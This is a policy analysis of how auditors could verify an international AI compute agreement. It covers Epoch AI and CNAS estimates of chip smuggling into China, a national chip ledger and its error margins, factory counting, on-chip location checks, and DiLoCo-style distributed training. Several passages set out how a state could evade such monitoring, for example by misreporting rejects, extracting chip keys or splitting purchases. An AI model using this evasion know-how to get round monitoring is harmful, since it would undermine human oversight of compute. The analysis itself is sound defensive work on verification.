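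Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when less reporting was available. It usually assumes that each dealer handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but it allows larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then raises the result because it expects only about 82% of smuggled chips to go through such dealers. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

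Epoch AI draws thousands of possible values from each calculation and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion calculation. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging raises the median because both calculations allow for a small chance of very high totals. It also narrows the interval, which may make the estimate look more certain than it is. The two lists share several cases and rely on some of the same journalists, so a reporting error could make both totals too high or both too low.

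### Nobody knows the detection rate

Epoch AI chose the 25% in the third step partly by looking at the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not from data on chips. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a smuggler once may reveal years of earlier shipments. The 25% is a sensible guess, but the total depends heavily on it.

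If the total is 530,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%, then about 132,500 H100e of alleged hardware remained after the discounts in the second step. Dividing that number by other detection rates gives very different totals. These calculations use single values rather than the full simulation.

| Share detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
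| 80% | 170,000 |

Every row uses the same smuggling cases, from which an auditor could conclude that investigators had missed anywhere from about 33,000 H100e to more than a million. Even the lower figure would be enough for 33 clusters of 1,000 H100 chips each.

More prosecutions would not show how much hardware has slipped past the records, because a rise could mean more smuggling or better policing. Tax offices avoid this problem by auditing some returns at random to see how much evasion their usual checks missed. An audit authority could do the same with chip buyers if it had the power to visit those it did not suspect. The random samples that Avellar and Grunewald propose would then measure the detection rate as well as catch evaders.

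The rate also doesn't measure how quickly hidden chips are found. The Earthmade servers count as detected, although they were allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024 and the arrest came in October 2026. A banned training run could take only days, so an auditor would want to know the share of hidden chips found within weeks, which is surely far below 25%.

### Other estimates

Two earlier estimates, which Epoch AI compared with its own, are somewhat lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. It models two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and another in which cloud companies set up as fronts buy large lots from server builders. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used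 the CNAS figure to project the trade into 2025.

| Median and 90% interval | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

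Epoch AI's median for the two years combined is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved fewer old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwells in 2025. An auditor who knew how many chips were missing but not which models could therefore badly misjudge the missing computing power.

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI took its method for resale and several of its numbers from CNAS. All three also depend on press reports. CNAS gathered some evidence of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can easily advertise chips they do not have.

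None of the three estimates can show whether a particular covert project exists. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would be 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and the interval around that median spans the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

### Would a treaty auditor do better?

An audit authority might have more money than the investigators who produced this record. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's export control bureau had about $55 million a year for enforcement. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for the bureau in fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export control workforce.

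China's cooperation would probably matter more than money. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so American investigators can see a dealer's advertisement but cannot send anyone to the shop. If China joined an agreement that banned undeclared stocks, inspectors could visit the shop within days of seeing the advertisement.

Even friendly governments have only partly helped each other. In a statement on the Megaspeed case, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explains that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police looked for false declarations instead. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore also asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and has received little. A treaty could require its members to answer such requests, and require companies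 to report any customer who refuses an inspection.

In other ways, an auditor would have a harder job. The smugglers in these cases were mostly private traders who needed suppliers, partners and customers, and left evidence with all of them. One of the defendants in the failed $170 million order allegedly drafted a sales pitch about getting Nvidia chips to China, and a partner told him to delete the references to China. A government that wanted chips for its own secret project would not have to advertise. Epoch AI similarly argues that journalists are much less likely to hear about companies that arrange their own smuggling than about dealers looking for buyers.

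Prosecutors can also pressure individuals in ways an international body could not. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Someone working on a state's covert project would face punishment for talking, and the police who might otherwise investigate would answer to the same government. A determined state could also afford prices that a private buyer may not be able to, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

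A state that imports its chips still depends on foreign sellers, whose records it does not control. The server builder's invoice, the seller's check on its customer and the export declaration would all be in another country. If that country cooperates, the auditor can ask the seller who the buyer was and whether anyone has seen the servers since. The Super Micro case suggests that the auditor should also test a few of the servers by switching them on.

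## Can every chip be accounted for from factory to data centre?

Smuggling investigations usually start with a suspicious sale. Chip accounting starts with every chip that exists and subtracts the ones an inspector could go and see, so it can reveal missing chips even when no single sale looked odd. For one country, the sum is:

**chips unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − declared in use − retired**

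Each term is a running total that starts when the country got its first AI chips. An auditor who starts counting later has to add an opening stock, and so has to trust someone's count of what the country already had. The auditor would also keep a separate account for each chip model, because a new chip can have several times the computing power of an old one.

### Five records and their errors

Factories have good reason to count their chips carefully, since customers pay for working ones. But they also reject many chips, and an outsider can't easily tell a defective chip from a working one that someone recorded as defective. For imports and exports, sellers' ledgers are more useful than customs files because they give the model and quantity. Data-centre operators would have to list chips in storage as well as chips in use, because otherwise the stored chips would look as if they had gone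 to a covert project.

Retired chips probably have the worst records. Owners may throw broken boards away, sell them for parts or leave them in a cupboard without recording it. A state could also report working chips as scrap, so the auditor would want to inspect the scrapped boards and note their serial numbers before anyone crushed them.

The figures in this example are invented.

| Term | Who holds the record | Chips | Possible error |
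|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Chip factories, packaging plants | 300,000 | ±15,000 |
| Imported | Customs, foreign sellers | 1,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Exported | Customs, domestic sellers | −100,000 | ±5,000 |
| Declared in use or storage | Data-centre operators | −1,100,000 | ±11,000 |
| Retired | Operators, recyclers | −70,000 | ±14,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | | **30,000** | **±31,000** |

The auditor finds 30,000 chips missing, give or take 31,000, so the country might have no hidden chips or 60,000. The 31,000 assumes that the five errors are independent, in which case some of them cancel out and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all five were in the same direction, they would add up to 65,000. Even if the auditor found no chips missing, an error of 31,000 could conceal 30,000 chips. The errors would have to shrink to about a thirtieth of their size for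 a shortfall of 1,000 chips to be noticeable at all.

Deliberate misreporting is harder to detect than honest mistakes, because a government with a covert project could influence every record except those of foreign sellers and buyers. It could hide 13,000 chips by understating production by 2% and overstating retirements by 10%, and each figure would still be within its normal margin of error.

Delays between sale and installation also make chips harder to account for. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that installing the chips can take weeks or months after the hardware arrives. If the country in the example imported its million chips evenly over two years, a two-month delay would mean that about 83,000 chips were recorded as sold but not yet as installed in a data centre, and the auditor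 would have to find out where they were.

### What a 1.5% error would mean for the whole world

Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. An auditor that accounted for 98.5% of this stock would have done better than the auditor in the example, but would still have missed about 300,000 H100e.

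A state could do a great deal with that many chips if it linked them together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 GPUs. That figure goes out of date quickly because, according to the United Nations brief, the computing used to train leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Counting operations gives a steadier measure. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100e working for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A ninetieth of that hardware, 300,000 H100e, would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁷ in the same time, more than three times the highest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues, so 300,000 hidden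 H100e could repeat that run in about three hours.

Public estimates are far too imprecise to reveal a gap of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, had a capacity of almost 4 million H100e, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. For this one company, the interval is more than four times as wide as the gap the auditor would be looking for. Much of the uncertainty comes from relying on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. An auditor who could read the order books of Google and its supplier Broadcom could count the chips instead.

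Even a complete list of owners would not show how many chips are in a given country, because American cloud companies commonly build data centres abroad. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under their suppliers' names. Its data also leaves out unsold stock held by chip companies.

Counts can differ widely even for a single country, such as China. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5%, or about a million H100 equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. CSIS put China's total at 4.6 million AI accelerators. Both could be right, because many of China's chips are much weaker than an H100 and the two counts may include different types of chip, but an auditor couldn't use either as a starting count.

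ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* approaches the question in two ways. One article tries to count every chip that China could have obtained by any means, and its companion works back from the computing that Chinese models need for training and use. An auditor could use both methods. If a country appeared to own far more chips than its known AI services needed, the surplus might be idle, miscounted or hidden, and inspectors would have a reason to ask which.

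### Why count chips instead of looking for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that an international agreement should put more weight on accounting for chips than on searching for data centres and checking what is inside them. They assume the violator is a well-funded government, which is a harder opponent than a smuggler.

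Scher and Thiergart argue that even small data centres could become worrying, because twenty sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one site with 100,000 if distributed training works well. They think a government could probably hide each of those sites, whose power use would be too modest to give them away, "if they have the chips to begin with". Their argument depends on that condition, because a state can find twenty buildings at home without help but may need a foreign seller to supply the 100,000 chips.

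Chips are also closer than data centres to what an agreement would restrict. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of the industry's power went to other work, though that share has probably fallen since. Inspectors who had to visit every medium or large data centre to look for AI chips would waste most of their time, and some visits would take them into buildings that run a government's classified networks.

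Counting chips at the factory is practical because fewer than 20 factories were needed to make the world's AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centres large enough to warrant inspection. By monitoring the factories, the auditor could count new chips before anyone could divert them.

This reasoning is persuasive for chips not yet made, but much less so for the 20 million H100e already sold, which left the factory before any such count existed. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, and consider monitoring chips the more reliable of the two. For the existing stock, monitoring data centres may be more reliable at first, because finding a large building full of servers is easier than reconstructing eight years of resales.

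A ledger also needs a firm rule about which chips to include. The United States had to revise its definition of an advanced chip after companies found ways around the first one. Scher and Thiergart worry that someone might pool gaming cards, which millions of people own. That danger still looks distant. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* relays an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, a project too large to keep secret. Leaving laptops out of the ledger therefore seems safe for now.

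### Chips made at home

A chip that a country makes and uses itself has no import declaration or foreign invoice. This matters most in China, where Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend and the company SMIC makes advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power by early 2026, at least by rated speed. This was partly because Nvidia's official exports paused after the United States tightened its rules. Such pauses shift more of China's supply to factories that foreign auditors cannot inspect.

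To count these chips, an audit authority would need access at several points. A factory makes chips by the hundred on slices of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Inspectors would need to know how many wafers entered production, how many good dies came out, how many finished chips left the packaging plant, and what happened to the rejects.

A packaging plant could hide working chips by reporting them as rejects. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays CSIS figures that came from government and industry sources. TSMC had made more than 2 million dies that ended up with Huawei. Each Ascend 910C contains two, so Huawei could assemble about a million chips, of which roughly 75%, or about 750,000, would survive packaging. If the plant told an auditor that only 70% survived, 50,000 working chips would be recorded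 as scrap. The auditor could not call 70% implausible, so someone would have to count the broken chips as well.

The packaging plant would be a good place for inspectors to count chips, because that is where the dies and memory become one product with a serial number. Inspectors could check the count against the memory used. If each chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks, a plant that used 800,000 sets of memory probably did not make only 700,000 chips. SMIC or Huawei might object strongly, since Washington could use figures on output and rejects to judge how well its export controls were working. A less intrusive arrangement might use cameras and sealed counters on the line, with visits at random times. This would reveal less about how the factory works, but it would still reveal how many chips the factory makes.

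The 2 million dies also show that chips counted as domestically made may be partly imported. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, describes how Huawei bought the dies through shell companies in violation of American export controls. TSMC's books recorded the sales but not the real customer. An auditor who added up TSMC's production would have got the world total right but assigned more than 2 million dies to the wrong place. Since the 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, those dies represented more computing power than the 300,000 H100e that a 1.5% error would leave unexplained.

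The equation therefore has to include loose dies, which customs codes do not distinguish from processors for phones and cars. After the Huawei purchases, the United States introduced a rule requiring due diligence by chip factories, to prevent similar purchases. If the same duty applied worldwide, a factory's customer list would be far more useful to an auditor.

States could also stockpile before the counting starts. IFP reports that American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth. Negotiations over an international agreement would probably last longer than that, and everyone would know about them. A government that expected to sign could use the time to buy memory. This would also make the auditor's cross-check on how many chips the country's factories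 could have made unreliable.

### Chips sold before anyone was counting

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence, and some of the buyers weren't obvious. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, went from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, its founder Liang said in an interview. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* adds that after High-Flyer built two data centres, only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many chips.

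An auditor looking for AI developers in those years might have overlooked an investment fund. The purchases were lawful, so nobody had to file an end-use statement that would now show where the chips went. Nvidia and its resellers may still have the invoices, but the chips could have changed hands several times since. Old chips are less worrying than new ones because they are slower and some will have failed. They still belong in the opening stock, though even an honest owner may be unable to account for them.

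### Could governments find 98.5% of existing chips?

The most optimistic published estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do, rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to take joint control of new chips, locate the old ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect.

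Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how investigators would find existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of all chips this way. The blog's author contributed some text to the scenario, so this account is sympathetic rather than independent.

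The estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects. It assumes that China tries hard to cheat, competently diverting chips from one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Under those conditions, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. That is an 80% interval, so the group allows a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

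One of the scenario's authors used a much smaller number when discussing it. In one branch of the story, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million.

| Figure | Share of world total | H100e out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Project in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
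| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if governments find 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The numbers are compatible. Finding 98.5% of chips is close to the bad end of the group's range for how many escape the search, while the 500,000 H100e figure comes from one scenario where the search goes better than the median. The median of 1.5 million also does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The group's members had different intuitions about these estimates and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

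Experience with smuggling suggests that accounting for 98.5% of chips is ambitious. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China is about 3.3% of the world's stock, and even the low end of its range is about 1.5%. Sellers' records give the wrong location for these chips. A treaty could open China's chip dealers to inspection, but a government that wanted to hide chips could also buy them from those dealers, since foreign records already place their chips in Malaysia or Thailand. To reach 98.5%, the United States would need to trace much of the smuggled stock inside China, with help from the government it suspected of hiding chips.

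How much the unaccounted-for chips matter depends on what the agreement allows. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The group's members think that progress depends heavily on computing power, and in their plan the monitored projects keep growing and stay far ahead. A long ban on AI development would remove that lead. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors concedes that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage under their plan but might matter if everyone else had stopped.

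The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to a ban, so its auditor would need a much more accurate ledger. The auditor's task would get a little easier over time. A reader in the same discussion suggests that GPUs mostly fail after about five years, and asks how a covert project would replace them. If that figure is roughly right, a hidden cluster would either shrink or need replacements, and each purchase would give the auditor another chance to find it, unless the state made the chips itself.

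### Keeping the ledger accurate after delivery

A correct count becomes out of date as soon as someone sells a server or moves it to another building. The simplest remedy is a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and address, and a duty to report every resale. The AI Futures Project would go further and require government permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten compares the project's proposed rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep their stock secure and accept inspections. The blog guesses that such rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

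No international registry tracks every chip from factory to data centre, but American rules include some of the checks one would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check their customers' identity as a bank would, and to prove that those customers do the same for their own customers. An outside laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. The rules accompanied a decision to sell certain chips to China, so they were meant to control particular exports, not to track the world's stock of chips.

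Elsewhere the duties are weaker. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, has published guidance to help companies recognise diversion schemes. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) examined newer guidance on chips bought by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and found no new duty on chip producers to check whether their orders end up with such subsidiaries. Firms that had already bought controlled hardware without a licence could keep using it until further notice. It is unclear how many chips Chinese firms bought this way. A registry that listed only the buyer and the address might show them as the property of a Malaysian company in Malaysia, which would be true but would leave out the Chinese parent.

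Rented computing creates a similar gap, because a chip may be where the ledger lists it while someone in another country uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). An auditor would need the cloud company's customer records as well as its inventory to know who was using the hardware.

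Inspectors also have to check that the registry matches the machines. They don't need to check every server, because a small random sample is likely to expose a large fraud. If a company declares 10,000 servers and 500 are dummies, inspectors who test 60 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only 50 are dummies, inspectors have to test almost 600 for the same chance, and those 50 could hide 400 missing chips. Inspectors would also have to switch on each server they sample, given the alleged use of dummies in the Super Micro case. Scher and Thiergart also propose security cameras, so that inspectors would know if declared chips left the building between visits.

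Trackers can cover the journey before that. Investigators could hide a small location device in a crate of servers and see whether it went to the declared address. The technology is ordinary, but the device tracks the crate, so it stops being useful once a smuggler unpacks the servers or finds it. Trackers might be most valuable in a random sample of shipments. If two out of 200 tracked crates went astray, the auditor could estimate that roughly 1% of crates were being diverted.

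An on-chip location check would keep working after delivery. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, trusted servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a message from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and back within ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. Delays along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer because the signal can't travel faster.

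The method would fail if a state extracted the key from the chip, because a cheap computer in Malaysia could then send the signed replies while the chip worked in China. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on such checks. The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, while tamper-resistant devices are developed. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that the tools for monitoring what declared data centres do were one to two years away.

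Location checks would also be better at catching chips that cross a border than chips that move across town. A reply within one millisecond places a chip inside a circle 200 kilometres wide, which may contain both a declared data centre and a secret one. A chip with no network connection would not reply. If the registry listed the chip, the auditor would know that something was wrong, but could not tell from the missing reply whether the chip was disconnected or broken.

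Most of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025 would need a visit or an added device before they could take part in the check. New chips could have it built in if both Huawei and Nvidia agreed, but a state that made chips in secret would leave it out.

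## Does spreading a project over many sites defeat the records?

Chip accounting may show an auditor that chips are missing, but not where they are. They are easier to find if they must work side by side in one large building, as they had to for most of the history of large AI models. Distributed training weakens that requirement, but it also wastes some computing power, so a project spread over many sites needs more chips or more time.

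### Why training usually happens in one place

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different batch of text. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups average their results to keep the copies identical. The chips exchange these updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

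*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes the usual requirements for training a large AI model as several thousand chips in one place, with enough power for all of them and very fast cables between them. One slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

An ordinary internet connection is too slow for this traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it would have taken about 5,000 years.

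Companies with fast private links can already spread a training run over distant sites. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept more than 96% of the speed it had reached in a single data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, though the companies have not published the distances between the sites.

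These companies split their training mainly because one place may not have enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. An auditor could easily find sites of that size. Small sites on slow connections would be much harder to find, and training across them requires a different method.

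### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each site work alone for long periods. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began, and sends off the difference.
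4. A coordinating program averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

The update in the last step also depends partly on the direction of earlier rounds. Plain averaging performed poorly in tests by Douillard and colleagues.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters of four bytes each, so one full update is 4 gigabytes. A site that sent an update after each of 64,000 training steps would upload 256,000 gigabytes, which would take 395 days at 60 megabits a second. If it sent one every 500 steps, it would upload 128 updates, or 512 gigabytes, which would take 19 hours at the same speed.

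In the original experiments, a model trained this way by eight separate workers predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same data and computing power. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Later methods also shrink each update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest changes, rounded them heavily and saved the remainder for later rounds. This made each update less than a hundredth of its full size.

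Reducing the traffic requires more computing power. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one site to produce an equally good model.

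Google DeepMind's newer results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained in eight separate groups, did about as well on text and image tests as conventionally trained models. The two findings may be compatible, since chance variation in test scores could hide a modest loss of efficiency. The paper also found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. The size of the loss for a frontier model is still unclear because these experiments were far smaller.

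The method also works between data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. That is far more bandwidth than a household has, but data centres can often get it without building a new network. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional exchanges over similar distances.

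### The largest runs so far

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute chips without central control. A covert government project would probably be distributed, because the government would want to control it. Most public evidence about training over ordinary internet connections comes from decentralised projects, whose organisers publish a lot because they want outsiders to join.

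The largest of these by computing power appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 per round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier project, INTELLECT-1, chips were busy about 82% of the time with a much smaller model.

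Covenant-72B was competent but dated. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests, though Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives figures for the computation used to train Covenant-72B and several better-known models.

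| Model | Trained over the internet? | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Yes | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 times |
| Covenant-72B | Yes | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 44 times |
| GPT-5 | No | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 140 times |

The gap to the largest models is wider. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The newest models of late 2026 may be further ahead, since the computation used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year.

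A more recent project, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but much less computing power. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that this early run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced, but lists its hardware as 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 15 H100s. At roughly the efficiency Cruz reports, they would need more than three years to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

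Training over the internet has grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, from a very small base. Epoch AI calculates that it would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years if both growth rates continued, but doubts that this will happen. Epoch AI thinks that engineers can probably solve the problem of slow connections, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to collect enough chips.

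That doubt is less reassuring when applied to a government, which could buy chips instead of waiting for volunteers. A covert project could also break an agreement without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B already used about half the computation at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, and both internet-trained models in the table were large enough to need monitoring under that treaty.

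Some later stages of development are even easier to spread out. In one common form of post-training, a trained model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Much of the work is producing attempts, which sites can do with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. More than 800 machines helped produce attempts for a model called INTELLECT-2, using four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether spreading out the work caused this.

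### Smaller sites, more chips

Suppose a covert project could do its work with 10,000 chips in one building. If it split the work across eight sites and lost efficiency at the rate Epoch AI calculates, it would need 15,000 chips to finish on the same schedule. Each site would hold only 1,875 chips, but the project would have to obtain 5,000 more chips in total.

The project could avoid buying the extra chips by training for 50% longer. It would then have to stay hidden for longer, and under an agreement based on operation counts, the longer run would be a larger violation.

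Renting computing power abroad has different effects from splitting up, because the project then owns no chips at all.

| Record | Project buys chips and splits them up | Project rents computing abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and shipping | Smaller deliveries, but more of them | No imported chips |
| Chip ledger | As many missing chips as before, or more | No missing chips |
| Power use and satellite pictures | Each site is less conspicuous | A data centre that may already be declared |
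| Purchasing and staff | More orders, sites and workers | A rental contract and a small team |
| Cloud customer and billing files | Nothing | Customer, type of chip, hours used |

If a project buys its own chips, splitting it across many sites damages the ledger less than any other record, which supports Scher and Thiergart's case for counting chips. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls to remain useful, because the new methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need.

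The ledger is no more accurate than before, though. An extra 5,000 missing chips would still be well within the error of 31,000 chips in the earlier example of a national account. Older chips would still matter, because a project can combine them with newer ones. In a small test, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* combined two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds, and the resulting model was about as good as one trained with all its chips synchronized.

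Spreading a project over many sites could make customs records either more or less likely to expose it. Suppose each large purchase has a 2% chance of making an official ask questions, and a project makes 40 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one draws attention is about 55%. If smaller purchases look more ordinary and the chance falls to 0.5% each, the probability for 40 purchases is 18%. Splitting helps the project if the chance per purchase falls faster than the number of purchases rises. Nobody has measured either rate for AI hardware. The chances may also not be independent, because an auditor who finds one purchase can ask the seller about the buyer's other orders.

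Rahman argues that equipping and maintaining hundreds of sites would take a much larger team than one data centre would, and any member might become a whistleblower. A government could reduce that risk by using staff who already work under secrecy rules, but it would still have to trust more people.

### Which checks would still work?

The draft treaty would count linked sites as one cluster, but an auditor who finds a small site would first have to notice that it is linked to others. Rahman's simulation suggests that sites too small to require registration could together exceed every training limit in the rules and proposals it covered. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so its precise figures are uncertain, but a registration threshold for individual buildings cannot by itself catch projects spread over many sites.

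Rahman also rates possible countermeasures separately for private groups and for states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

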